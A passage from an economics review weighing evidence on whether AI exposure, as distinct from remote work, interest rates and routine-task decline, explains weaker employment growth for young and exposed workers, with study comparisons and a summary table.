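Half of the original link between exposure and use therefore reflected workers' characteristics, whether they used computers and where they worked. Computer use is also a large part of what makes a job suitable for remote work, which supports the suspicion that exposure to AI and exposure to remote work are hard to separate.

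Task content also affects adoption. Among workers in the same occupation, exposure was more likely to lead to AI use when the job involved more problem solving, learning and difficult decisions. Repetitive and monotonous work did not have this effect. This complicates using the analytical index as a control. Suppose that actual AI use equals X + 0.3 NRA, where X is the exposure score and NRA is the analytical index. Suppose also that each unit of use lowers employment growth by 0.02, and that analytical work would otherwise raise it by 0.03. A regression on X and NRA then gives −0.02 for exposure and 0.03 − 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.024 for analytical work. The exposure coefficient is correct for occupations that differ only in exposure, but it omits the growth that analytical jobs lose because their workers use AI more.

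Danish researchers Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked adoption to outcomes by combining surveys of chatbot use in 11 exposed occupations with government records. According to Lambert and Schindler, Humlum and Vestergaard found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Frank and colleagues report that in a second wave, almost everyone used chatbots in workplaces that supported them, but there was still no measurable effect on earnings. Users had earned more than non-users before ChatGPT existed, so simply comparing their pay would have wrongly attributed that existing gap to AI.

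Comparing people within the same occupation keeps task content nearly constant without any indices, but it mainly covers people who already have jobs. If firms respond to AI by not hiring, the people they would have hired are missing from both the AI users and the non-users. Meng and Chen note that the Danish researchers also found no decline in early-career work specific to workplaces that adopted AI, which weakens this objection for Denmark but not necessarily for the United States.

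Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, use differences in exposure between firms, which removes the need to control for the indices. They matched the AI applications each firm developed between 2010 and 2023, mostly before generative AI, to the tasks of its employees. Their regressions include a separate effect for each occupation in each year, which absorbs anything that is the same for an occupation in every firm that year, including all five indices and its suitability for remote work. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered an occupation's share of a firm's employment by about 14.5 percent over five years. When the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, workers could shift their time to the others, and a one-standard-deviation increase in concentration raised the share by about 7.5 percent. Adopting firms also grew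 faster, so the net effect on exposed occupations was small.

Gan compared the same occupation across sectors that had used more or less AI in 2017. After 2022, execution-heavy occupations grew more slowly in the high-adoption sectors, by 0.5 percent a year for a one-standard-deviation increase in both execution content and AI adoption. But the estimate for 2016–19 was similar, though imprecise, and the AI estimate became positive when the regression controlled for use of specialized software. Sectors that adopted AI early had also adopted other software early, so it is hard to separate their effects using industry data.

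### Separating AI from the other shocks

| Study | Outcome | Main comparison or control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US employment at ages 22 to 25 | Older workers, firm-wide changes | Gap of 19 percent by June 2026 |
| Meng and Chen | Young and older employment in US industries | Earlier downturns | Gap of about 16 percent, similar to 2001 and 2008 |
| Frank and colleagues | US unemployment claims | Interest rates | Rise began in early 2022 |
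| Gan | Growth of US white-collar occupations | Routine intensity | Exposure slope negative since 2012, steeper after 2022 |
| Lambert and Schindler | Junior share of hires in four countries | Remote-work exposure | AI estimate falls by about 70 percent |
| Fairlie and Wu | US graduate unemployment | Older graduates, young non-graduates | No significant rise in summer 2026 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish earnings and hours | Use of chatbots | Little or no effect |

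The five indices are most useful against the claim that AI-exposed jobs were shrinking only because they were routine. Routine intensity is nearly unrelated to white-collar exposure, and its effect on employment is too small to explain the gap among young workers. However, the slower growth of exposed occupations since 2012 remained after Gan controlled for routine intensity. A regression with all five indices, each with its own effect in each period, could show how much of that slower growth comes from the analytical and interpersonal parts of the work.

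Controlling for the indices cannot separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, higher interest rates or the reversal of pandemic hiring. Remote work could be added as a sixth control, because its rank correlation with AI exposure is 0.77, which leaves some occupations high on one measure and low on the other.

Bank tellers, hotel desk clerks and medical receptionists are useful cases because much of their work involves handling information, but they usually have to be on site. If AI reduces junior hiring, young people should lose ground in these jobs too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues come close to this test when they exclude remotable occupations. But this probably removes most programmers and analysts and leaves clerical jobs, which computers had been eliminating since the 1980s, as the main exposed group. Controlling for the routine cognitive index is therefore most important in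 the sample that rules out remote work.
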